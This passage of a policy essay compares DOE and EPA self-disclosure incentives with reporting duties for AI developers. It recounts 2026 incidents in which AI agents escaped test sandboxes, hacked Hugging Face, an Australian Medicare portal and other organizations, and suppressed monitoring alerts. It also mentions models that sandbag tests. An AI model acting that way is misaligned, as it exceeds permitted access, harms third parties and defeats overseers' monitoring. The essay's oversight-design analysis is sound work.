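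GAO also found that DOE's local offices disagreed about which facilities the quality assurance rule covered. They had placed about 2,000 facilities under the radiation protection rule and about 560 under the quality assurance rule. They applied the quality assurance rule to the closed reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina but not to similar reactors at Hanford. DOE's enforcement office suspected that some contractors had used confusing guidance to avoid accountability. A contractor that leaves a facility off the list of those covered by the quality assurance rule has no violations of that rule to report there, even if it runs the facility badly.

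The auditors also compared fines with contract fees. In fiscal year 1998 the University of California received 96 percent of its available $6.4 million fee for running Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, although DOE had assessed $313,125 in penalties for serious nuclear safety violations there. The university was exempt from paying the penalties. For the following year, poor performance on safety and health could reduce its fee by at most $252,000.

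In March 1999 DOE moved to put a contractor's entire fee at risk for poor safety performance. This gave contractors a stronger reason to prevent accidents, but it also increased what they could lose by revealing a problem.

DOE generally agreed with GAO's conclusions. It outlined a strategy for completing the missing rules and described steps to clarify which facilities the quality assurance rule covered. It left the exemption to Congress, which changed the law six years later.

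### Violations that nobody recognized

GAO's doubt about self-reporting came from an inspection at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1997 a welder working in a contaminated area of a closed uranium enrichment building was fatally burned. Department of Energy (DOE) accident investigators treated the death mainly as a failure of industrial safety. The inspection report, *Reporting at Oak Ridge of Potential Noncompliances With DOE Price-Anderson Amendments Act* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 1999), examined whether the contractor had also broken nuclear safety rules and, if so, whether it had reported the violations.

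They found four potential noncompliances. Nobody had been assigned to watch for fire, the supervisor had not inspected the work area, and nobody had surveyed it for chemical hazards. The fourth concerned the rules for protective clothing. The contractor had not reported any of these as nuclear safety violations in either the NTS or its own tracking system.

The contractor doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. It asked the enforcement office whether the accident had nuclear safety implications, but only because the accident had happened in a nuclear facility. DOE's own accident board described the broken procedures but didn't recognize them as possible violations of nuclear safety rules either. A larger discount would not have led the contractor to report these violations, because it did not know it had anything to disclose.

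The Inspector General recommended that accident boards consider nuclear safety rules, tell the contractor about possible violations and send relevant reports to the enforcement office. DOE's managers agreed and began making changes.

Later audits raised related concerns. At Ashtabula, Ohio, the Department of Energy (DOE) Inspector General found radiological work that neither a nuclear license nor DOE's nuclear safety procedures covered. A private company owned the site, so it was unclear which rules should have applied. The inspectors asked the enforcement office to decide whether anyone had violated DOE's regulations, and DOE officials later clarified who had jurisdiction.

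The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding Contractor Misrepresentation on Occupational Safety and Health Administration Documentation* (2022) examines accident and injury reporting and makes two recommendations to officials including the manager of cleanup at Oak Ridge. Injury records matter here because DOE's enforcement staff check them for unreported problems.

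### Concealment and retaliation

Some underreporting is deliberate. The false safety checks in Idaho are one example. In another case, which DOE cited in 1997, staff at a Sandia research reactor destroyed records after an automatic shutdown and an unauthorized restart. In 2003, two operators at Savannah River, on a manager's advice, recorded lower radiation doses than their monitors had shown.

In all three cases the contractor's own inquiries uncovered the false or missing records. DOE waived all of Sandia's $40,000 fine and cut the penalty for Savannah River's false dose records by 25 percent because the operator had identified and reported them. These cases suggest that a contractor can benefit from exposing its own staff. They can't show how often staff conceal something successfully, because successful concealment never enters the record.

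Other employees may know about a concealed violation, but they have to feel safe enough to report it. DOE issued its first notice of violation for retaliation in 2005, nine years after it started enforcing its nuclear safety rules. Safety and Ecology Corporation, a subcontractor at the Portsmouth site in Ohio, had dismissed an employee in 1999 after the employee raised safety concerns. A DOE hearing office ordered the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, but the company appealed, and the dispute took about five years. DOE then fined the company $55,000.

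The enforcement office said such conduct could discourage others from raising concerns. Its only other recorded response from this period was a 2004 enforcement letter to the operator of Savannah River about a reprisal against an employee. Two cases in two years, after almost none before, could mean that retaliation was rare, that employees seldom complained, or that few complaints survived years of appeals. DOE evidently thought it was missing cases, because it arranged for its hearing office and the Department of Labor to tell it about relevant ones.

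### Why report counts cannot settle the matter

The number of reports depends on how many violations occur, what share of them contractors find and what share of those they report. A rise in the total can therefore result from more violations, better detection or fuller reporting.

The rise in reports to DOE, from 86 in 1996 to 264 in 2000, is equally consistent with safety becoming much worse or slightly better. Suppose that in 1996 there were 430 violations serious enough to report, and that contractors found 40 percent of them and reported half of those, which gives 86 reports. If contractors found and reported the same shares in 2000, 264 reports would mean that violations had risen to 1,320. But if disclosure had become much better, with contractors finding 75 percent of violations and reporting 88 percent of those, the 264 reports could have come from only 400 violations.

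DOE preferred the second kind of explanation, taking the increase in 1997 as a sign that contractors had accepted the need to find and report noncompliances. This is plausible, because the rules and the database were new and contractors were learning to use them. But over the same period DOE also brought more requirements under enforcement and revised its reporting thresholds. Either change could have affected the count even if contractors' willingness to report stayed the same.

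Comparing contractors doesn't solve the problem. In 2005 Fluor Hanford filed 30 NTS reports, the operator of Savannah River filed 11 and the operator of Y-12 filed three. Fluor Hanford might have had more violations, looked harder for them or done more hazardous work. Argonne filed eight that year, a respectable number for a laboratory, yet DOE's reviewers found that its system for identifying and correcting problems had deteriorated badly since 2000.

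The record also has no comparison group of similar sites that faced fines without the credit, because DOE offered the same credit to every contractor from the time it began issuing fines. Outside measures of safety are scarce too. In the department's *Fiscal Year 2020 Enforcement Activities Overview* (2020), the Secretary described DOE as a "self-regulating agency". DOE's contract ratings have not always been reliable. GAO found that DOE had consistently rated safety at Brookhaven National Laboratory as good or excellent, even though radioactive tritium was leaking into an aquifer that supplied drinking water to nearby residents.

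DOE could learn more by comparing contractors' reports with independent inspections. If inspectors who had not seen the reports found 50 violations at a site, and the contractor had already reported 30 of them, its reports would seem to cover about 60 percent of the violations inspectors can find. Repeating the comparison over several years would show whether disclosure was improving. The estimate would be too high if both groups tended to notice the same obvious problems, but it would still be more informative than a count of reports.

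Better measurement was still needed after the early program. In October 2007, GAO issued an audit of the nuclear weapons laboratories with the words "Actions Needed to Determine the Effectiveness of Safety Improvement Efforts" in its title. The audit is listed in LegiStorm's *Nuclear facility safety*.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy

Better evidence comes from the Audit Policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has many more participants. The policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, rewards companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations of environmental law.

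EPA divides a fine into two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that meets nine conditions owes nothing for the first part. The conditions include disclosing the violation within 21 days of discovery, normally correcting it within 60 days, and acting before a regulator or someone else would have found it. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. If a company didn't find the violation through an audit or a compliance management system but meets every other condition, EPA reduces the first part by 75 percent.

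Suppose a company saved $30,000 by delaying a pollution control, and EPA would normally add $100,000 for the seriousness of the violation. Credit reduces only the $100,000, so the company would owe $130,000 without credit, $55,000 with the 75 percent reduction and $30,000 with full credit. EPA may waive the $30,000 if it is insignificant, but otherwise the company cannot profit from the delay. DOE does not separate savings from the rest of the penalty when it gives credit.

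The 2000 text is still the basis of the program. Since December 2015, EPA has taken most disclosures through an online system called eDisclosure. For some violations of chemical reporting laws, the system automatically confirms that the company owes no penalty. For most other violations, EPA acknowledges the disclosure but doesn't decide whether the company qualifies unless the agency later considers enforcement. Companies in this second group therefore face some of the same uncertainty as DOE's contractors.

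### What researchers learned from comparison groups

Because many companies never used the Audit Policy, researchers could compare those that disclosed violations with those that didn't. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) combined data on disclosures under the policy with facilities' enforcement histories to study what led facilities to disclose. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced one of several kinds of enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed.

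Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, studied hazardous waste facilities and found that those that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose violations, which fits Short and Toffel's result. She also found that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected later, and that facilities with poor compliance records gained more from this than those with good records. She concluded that a company might disclose strategically to reduce future enforcement, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned.

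Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether regulators were right to scrutinize facilities less after they reported their own violations. They compared similar facilities, some of which had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves and some of which had not. Regulators did scrutinize the disclosing facilities less, but those facilities also improved their legal compliance and environmental performance. On average, the lighter scrutiny seems to have been justified.

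None of this proves that disclosure caused the improvement. A new manager who takes compliance seriously might both disclose old violations and prevent new ones, and statistically matching facilities can't fully control for that change. Fewer inspections also mean fewer chances for regulators to record a violation, so the improvement in environmental performance is more persuasive than the improvement in compliance.

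### What carries over to a few closely watched contractors

The link between enforcement and disclosure probably applies to DOE. Stafford found more disclosure where regulators were more active, as the theory predicts, and so did Short and Toffel. But their EPA studies compared facilities that faced very different levels of scrutiny. DOE has staff at or near its major sites, so one more visit may change little for problems that are easy to see. An extra visit could matter more for problems hidden in calculations, software or records, where the chance of discovery is still low.

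The reward of fewer inspections is harder for DOE to copy. EPA and the states oversee too many facilities to inspect them all, so when they skip one, they can inspect another. DOE cannot stop watching a plutonium plant just because its operator reported a violation. It can offer something similar by accepting the contractor's investigation instead of conducting its own, as it did in 2000 when two Hanford contractors found faulty welds in pipe meant for nuclear waste. The contractors paid a total of $150,000. DOE said that avoiding a full investigation freed its staff to concentrate on contractors that were less aggressive about finding problems.

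Toffel and Short's finding that disclosers improved is the least certain to carry over. It is an average across many facilities, some of which may have disclosed without improving. GAO counted 34 DOE nuclear sites in 1999, and a few large contractors ran many of them. With so few contractors, the average is a poor guide to whether a particular one deserves trust, and a mistake about one of them could leave a major nuclear site with too little oversight.

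## What an AI developer would have to disclose

DOE can base its whole program on noncompliances because detailed rules cover most of the ways a nuclear site can become dangerous. AI developers work under far fewer rules, and the most alarming thing a developer learns about its model may not violate any of them. If a contract required developers to disclose only noncompliances, the government would miss much of what it needs to know.

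Suppose a developer supplies a model to a government agency. The developer promises in the contract to run its hacking tests, which measure how well a model can break into computer systems, only on machines cut off from the internet. An engineer then finds an open connection on a test machine. No model has used it, but the developer has breached a safety requirement, much like the contractor that missed the fan test. If a model had found the connection first and used it to enter another company's network, the developer would also have an incident that affected outsiders.

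If the machines are properly sealed and the model breaks into well-defended practice systems that every earlier model had failed to breach, the developer has discovered a dangerous capability. It has broken no rule, and the test has worked as intended.

An incident can also happen without a breach of contract. If the contract had contained no terms about the internet, the model could have entered the other company's network without the developer breaking any of its promises.

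### Why a discount cannot reward reporting a capability

Mitigation credit takes a percentage off a base penalty. A capability that breaks no rule has no base penalty, so there is nothing to reduce. In the earlier condition for reporting, R + L ≤ p(F + L′), both fines are zero, which leaves

L ≤ pL′

Suppose reporting a violation would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million, and the government has a 10 percent chance of discovering the violation by itself. Reporting saves money only if discovery would cost the developer more than $500 million in lost business and trust. A larger penalty discount for self-reporting would not change the cost of the delay or the loss from discovery.

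The same problem affects testing. If a developer must report its test results, and reporting a capability costs more than the risk of being found out, the developer saves money by not running the test, even if the test is free. Developers do have other reasons to test. They need to know what to guard against, and a strong result can attract customers, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders. The prospect of attracting customers is a much weaker reason to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

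A contract can create the missing violation by requiring the developer to report the capability. The developer would then break the contract by concealing the capability, though still not by having it. DOE already does something similar when it cites a contractor for failing to make a required report. A developer that stayed silent would face a fine, F, that it could avoid by reporting. With the same figures, and no other cost of discovery, F would have to reach $500 million before the developer saved money by reporting. Few contracts would contain a penalty that large, so a reporting duty also needs terms that lower the cost of reporting.

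### Defining a reportable result

DOE's contractors found the term "nuclear safety" too vague, and "dangerous capability" is even vaguer. A workable contract would name the test, the score that triggers a report and the test conditions, including the tools available, the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards are on.

The safeguards matter because they can hide what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) said it ran the hacking evaluation behind the July breach without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability. A score with the filters on would have been less informative about what someone who stole the models could do with them.

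A threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail 20 attempts in a row about 12 percent of the time. It takes 29 attempts to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5 percent. A contract could therefore require a report when a model crosses the threshold or when the developer cannot rule out, at a stated level of confidence, that the model has crossed it. A developer that tested too little would then have to report its uncertainty. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model is trying to succeed. More attempts won't help if the model recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms.

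The second trigger could produce too many reports. A cautious developer could report for every new model that it can't rule anything out, which would tell the government little. The contract could limit this by requiring the developer to attach its test results, explain which question the results left open, and give a date for the next test.

The duty also has to cover models that the government hasn't bought. According to OpenAI, the pre-release model involved in the July breach was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. A contract limited to the delivered product would not have covered that model. The deadline should run from the day someone records the result, so that slow screening can't postpone it.

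### The Hugging Face breach

Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026, which can be compared using DOE's questions about discovery and promptness. DOE has no authority over these cases, so the judgments below apply its questions only by analogy. They rest mainly on the companies' own accounts of who found what, when, and whom they told, and not on any finding by a regulator or court.

The most serious case became public when its victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on July 16 that it had detected an intrusion into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but nobody had yet traced the intrusion to OpenAI.

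According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led the company to its own agents, and the next day it connected them to the intrusion. It notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement publicly on July 21. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

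Going public within two days of the alert is fast by DOE's 20-day standard. But an outsider had found and announced the intrusion, which made it self-disclosing, so DOE would normally give no credit for discovery. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it could not reasonably have found the underlying problem earlier, because in late May one of its teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

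OpenAI might still earn credit for its corrections, which included quarantining the model, delaying major training runs and publishing a technical report. DOE would probably also look at the earlier repair. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, but agents regained internet access through that software on July 8. As with the missed fan test, the question is whether the first correction fixed the underlying cause.

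The late-May sighting shows why a developer should have to report a violation even if no one has been harmed yet. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems about six weeks later, on July 11. If a contract had required OpenAI to report any unauthorized internet access during testing, the report would have been due well before then.

### Breaches that the victims had not noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. On July 27 it notified the organizations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was involved. When it published its findings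 on July 30, it was still trying to reach one of the three organizations. The other two had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic's response comes close to what DOE wants from a contractor. Anthropic treated an accident elsewhere as a reason to check its own work, found violations that nobody else had reported and told those affected within three days. DOE might still reduce the credit because the evidence had been in Anthropic's records since April. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, so the July search may not have found everything.

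Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A spokesperson said Google had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that the companies had been told, and that Google saw no need to disclose the hacks publicly because they had not harmed the companies.

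Confirming the story only after a newspaper published it looks bad, but under DOE's approach Google would not lose credit for that alone. DOE gives credit for reporting to DOE, and contractors don't have to make a public announcement. Google's credit would depend on when it told the authorities, and outsiders can't judge whether it was prompt without that date. The lack of harm would not excuse failing to tell a regulator.

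The accounts of who discovered the problem also differ. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that it told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July. Anthropic says it notified Irregular. Both may be true, since Irregular could have checked its other clients after hearing from one. But credit for discovery depends on who found the problem first, so a contract should require dated notices between a developer and its testing firms, and should start the developer's deadline when either finds a problem. It should also let the government warn other developers, since four companies had the same weakness here and the public learned about it in stages over seven weeks.

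### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on documents the government released on November 23. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing old test and training runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

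OpenAI discovered this breach itself, which would count in its favor. But DOE's 20-day deadline would have fallen on September 1 at the latest, so the notice came at least nine days late and would earn no reporting credit from DOE. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". A short first report, like those DOE accepts, would have removed this reason for delay.

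OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia first saw it about 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, whose office learned of the breach on September 19, criticized both the delay and the manner of the notice. OpenAI was responsible for the 29 days before the email, but most of the nine-day delay that followed was within the government. A contract could prevent both the misdirected email and the government's delay by naming an official to receive reports and setting a deadline for that official to pass them on.

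The released messages also show that a government may want to keep a breach quiet. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Secrecy can be justified, for example while a flaw remains unrepaired. But an agency embarrassed by a breach also has an interest in hiding it, so a developer should report to an independent office as well as to its customer. Other governments may face the same conflict. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI's review also found unexpected agent activity on websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

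### Reporting without harm or a broken rule

On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intentions. An incident can qualify for disclosure even if it harmed no one and isn't part of a pattern, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). This standard is broader than DOE's thresholds for NTS reports.

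OpenAI published six incidents with the framework. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from May 25 to August 9, so the reports appeared 38 to 114 days after discovery. For future cases, Information Age's documents mention targets of six business days for incidents ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Both are shorter than DOE's 20 calendar days.

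Under OpenAI's framework, the company screens its own incidents. Researchers report them to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. DOE contractors also screen their own problems, but DOE staff can check the results. OpenAI has said it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers.

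The clearest disclosure of a capability was OpenAI's, about GPT-6 Astra. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model would reach Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that on September 1, before releasing the model, OpenAI said Astra had reached that level. OpenAI found the capability through its own assessment, and no victim or outsider forced the announcement.

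DOE's credit would not apply here. But a contract with the triggers described above would have required a report at both stages, and the first report would have given the government more than three weeks' notice of the second stage. An outsider can't tell whether the August statement was prompt without knowing when OpenAI's tests first pointed to the Critical level. A contract could let the government check this by requiring the developer to keep dated test results and make them available for inspection.

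### When a disclosure becomes evidence

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also alleges at least 80 other cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026).

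Some of the evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes from the company itself. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the attorney general cited OpenAI's own report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. He wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct he alleges. OpenAI answered that every major developer faced the same challenge and that it had been open about the problem, pointing to its technical reports and disclosure framework.

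The court may reject some or all of these claims. The breach was also public before OpenAI said anything, so silence would not have protected the company. But the suit puts developers in the position Coors was in when Colorado sought fines for emissions the brewery had discovered itself. A developer deciding whether to publish an unflattering finding now has to consider that a state may quote it in a complaint. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so a developer can't assume that publishing less would be safer.

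### What the reporting laws require

Three laws require developers of advanced AI models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
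|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | Closely modeled on California's list | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
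| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from the state's public records law | Appears similar to California's | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Express credit for the developer's own notice | None | None | None under Article 101 |

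The California list is narrow, mainly covering physical injury and catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model can therefore break into another company and copy its data without triggering a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the list did not cover OpenAI's July breach, an omission that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards as a mistake.

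OpenAI has since asked California to fill part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That wording fits the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google incidents well because it doesn't depend on injury. Monitoring would help developers find such incidents, but the state would still need a separate rule requiring developers to report them.

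The EU's list is similarly weak on hacking that causes no serious harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, goes further by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

Both California and the EU require some information about models even when nothing has gone wrong. Large developers in California must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Under Article 52 of the EU Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold avoids arguments about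 test results, but the amount of computing is a rough guide to danger. It could cover a large model with little hacking ability, and it does not show when further training makes a model much better at hacking.

None of the three laws imposes a general duty to report a breach of a safety requirement if the breach has not led to an incident. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can owe a penalty of up to $1 million. If it volunteers the breach, it gives the attorney general evidence for that penalty, and the law does not provide for a reduction. The attorney general could be lenient in a settlement, but a developer can't rely on that when deciding whether to report.

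The EU Act does credit self-reporting by other companies. Article 99 covers fines on providers and users of AI systems, including high-risk systems such as hiring tools. In setting these fines, authorities should consider how they learned of the violation and, in particular, whether the company told them, along with its cooperation and efforts to limit the harm. The Act sets no percentage reduction for reporting, so the value of reporting is even less certain than under DOE's policy.

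Article 101, which covers fines on developers of general-purpose models, lists fewer factors. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the developer has made, including under a code of practice. Article 101 does not mention prompt notification, though the Commission might still treat it as a reason for a smaller fine.

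The EU expressly rewards self-reporting by the maker of a hiring tool, but makes no such promise to the developers of the most powerful models. This omission matters because EU fines are large enough for a discount to influence a developer. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, and halving it would save €300 million. Halving California's maximum fine would save only $500,000, which is trivial compared with the $50 million cost of a delayed release in the earlier example.

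## Contract terms that would reward an AI developer for disclosure

None of the three AI reporting laws guarantees a smaller penalty to a developer of advanced models that reports its own violations. A government that buys AI could guarantee this in its contracts. It could base the terms on several clauses that US agencies already use for contractors that report their own failures.

### Clauses already in use

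Besides fining its contractors, DOE can cut their fees. Under *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), a clause for contracts to run DOE sites, the contracting officer (the official who administers the contract) can reduce the fee a contractor has earned if it fails to meet safety or security requirements. The size of the cut depends on the degree of failure:

| Degree | Example from the safety rules | Share of the period's fee |
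|---|---|---|
| First | A failure that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker | 26% to 100% |
| Second | A breakdown of the safety management system | 11% to 26% |
| Third | Failure to notify DOE of an event when the contract requires it | Up to 11% |

The officer must consider mitigating factors, which can bring the cut below these ranges. They include the contractor's self-identification of the problem, its response, and its earlier efforts to prevent the event. The clause doesn't assign a percentage to any of these factors, so a contractor can't calculate how much a report will save it.

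The penalty for failing to report depends on what goes unreported. Failing to report a safety event is a third-degree failure, so hiding a serious event adds at most 11 percent to the cut for the event itself. Failing to promptly report the loss of Top Secret information is a first-degree failure, which normally brings a cut of at least 26 percent. An AI contract should follow the security rule, because the safety rule puts concealment among the failures with smaller penalties.

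Defense Department contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Under *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, contracting officers may not treat a reported incident "by itself" as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. Careful companies get hacked too, and this rule stops officials from assuming a company was negligent just because it reported. The government must also protect the proprietary information in the report. Contractors don't get immunity, however, since the department can ask for access to the affected systems and draw its own conclusions from what it finds.

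A third clause, from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) that governs most federal purchasing, requires disclosure without offering a discount. Under FAR's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), a contractor must tell the agency's Inspector General, with a copy to the contracting officer, when it has credible evidence of a crime connected with the contract that involves fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest or illegal gratuities. The contractor must also disclose violations of the civil False Claims Act, which penalizes false requests for government money. The clause does not mention overpayments, which other parts of the regulation cover. According to FAR's *Contract clauses*, it belongs in contracts expected to exceed $7.5 million and last at least 120 days.

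Briefing Papers (2015), a series for government contract lawyers, called it "unprecedented" for a company to commit in advance to telling a customer that it may have done something wrong. Contractors have nevertheless accepted this duty as a condition of doing business. The duty would not cover most of what an AI developer has to disclose, because a finding such as a model's ability to break into networks does not involve fraud or a false claim.

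The wording of this third clause may change because the government is rewriting the whole regulation. Defense contracting officers have used a revised version of the part on improper business practices since February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 3*. The first four proposed rules of the wider rewrite appeared in June, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026). The clause was still in the codified regulation in March, and the National Law Review's *The Government Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026) listed mandatory disclosure among contractors' obligations in August.

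### When a fee cut and a fine follow the same event

DOE can both fine a contractor and cut its fee for a nuclear safety violation, according to its process overview, but it must choose one for a worker safety violation. The Department of Energy (2005) traced the difference to Congress, which had let it use both penalties for security violations but required it to choose in the later worker safety statute. Its acquisition rule, *Worker safety and health*, therefore requires the contracting officer to coordinate with the enforcement office before pursuing a fee cut. The officer also needs a senior procurement official's agreement to cut the fee, or to decide against a cut for a failure that would normally bring one.

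One accident can involve both worker safety and nuclear safety rules. In 2016 the Department of Energy cited the operator of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant for violating both over two events there in 2014.

Deciding the fine and the fee separately makes it hard to promise anything to a contractor that reports. In the earlier example of a ten-day violation, reporting reduces the fine to zero, discovery brings a fine of $1,965,000, and DOE has a 10 percent chance of finding the violation. Suppose the contractor has also earned a $10 million fee, which DOE would cut by 26 percent if it discovered the violation. Staying silent would then cost the contractor an average of 0.1 × ($1,965,000 + $2,600,000), or $456,500. Reporting saves the contractor money only if it loses less than about 4.6 percent of its fee by doing so.

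The normal range for a second-degree failure starts at 11 percent, or $1.1 million. Even if the enforcement office waived the whole fine, the contractor would still do better by keeping quiet, unless the contracting officer went far below the usual range. NNSA coordinated the two penalties in the Y-12 case, but only at its own discretion and after the event. An AI contract should instead cap in advance the total a developer can lose to the government by reporting.

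### A release delayed at a cost of $60 million

For an AI developer, the largest cost of disclosure may come from a delayed release rather than from fees or fines. Suppose a company supplies a model to an agency and is about to release a new version commercially, but its tests show that the new version can break into well-defended networks. If the company tells the agency, it will have to delay the release while it adds safeguards, at a cost of $60 million. If it doesn't, there is a 30 percent chance that the agency will find out, and the company would then face the same delay and a penalty, F, for concealment.

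The contract charges nothing for a prompt report, so in millions of dollars the earlier condition for telling becomes

60 ≤ 0.3(F + 60)

F must therefore be at least $140 million. At that figure, silence also costs $60 million on average (30 percent of $200 million).

Now suppose the contract pays half the cost of the delay, but only to a developer that reports. Reporting costs the company $30 million instead of $60 million, and the necessary penalty falls to $40 million. The table gives the minimum penalty for other chances of discovery and other payments:

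| Share of delay cost paid to reporters | 10% chance of discovery | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $540 million | $140 million | $60 million |
| 25% | $390 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $240 million | $40 million | $0 |
| 75% | $90 million | $0 | $0 |

If a violation has a 30 percent chance of being discovered, a $30 million payment for reporting it can replace a $100 million penalty for concealing it. The payment can be smaller because a developer that reports is certain to receive it, while one that stays silent will probably never pay the penalty. But the government would have to pay $30 million for every such report, whereas the threat of a penalty costs it very little if it works.

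The government could achieve the same result by reviewing the safeguards faster. If most of the $60 million comes from waiting for that review, a guaranteed decision in half the time would save the developer about $30 million. Officials would have to keep enough reviewers available, and they could not approve a model just because the deadline had arrived.

At these minimum penalties, the developer does equally well by reporting or hiding what it already knows, so it has no financial reason to pay for a test. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a one-in-five chance of revealing the capability. To cover that cost, reporting has to leave the developer $10 million better off than silence. The penalty must then be about $173 million without the payment, or $73 million with it. Both figures assume that a developer that skipped the test would be as likely to be found out as one that hid the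 result, and would pay the same penalty.

If the contract penalized only deliberate concealment, a developer that never tested would risk the delay but not the penalty. A 30 percent chance of losing $60 million is an expected loss of $18 million, less than the $30 million that a report would cost even with the payment. The developer would save money by not testing, even if the test were free, so the contract has to require testing.

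### The trigger, the deadline and the recipient

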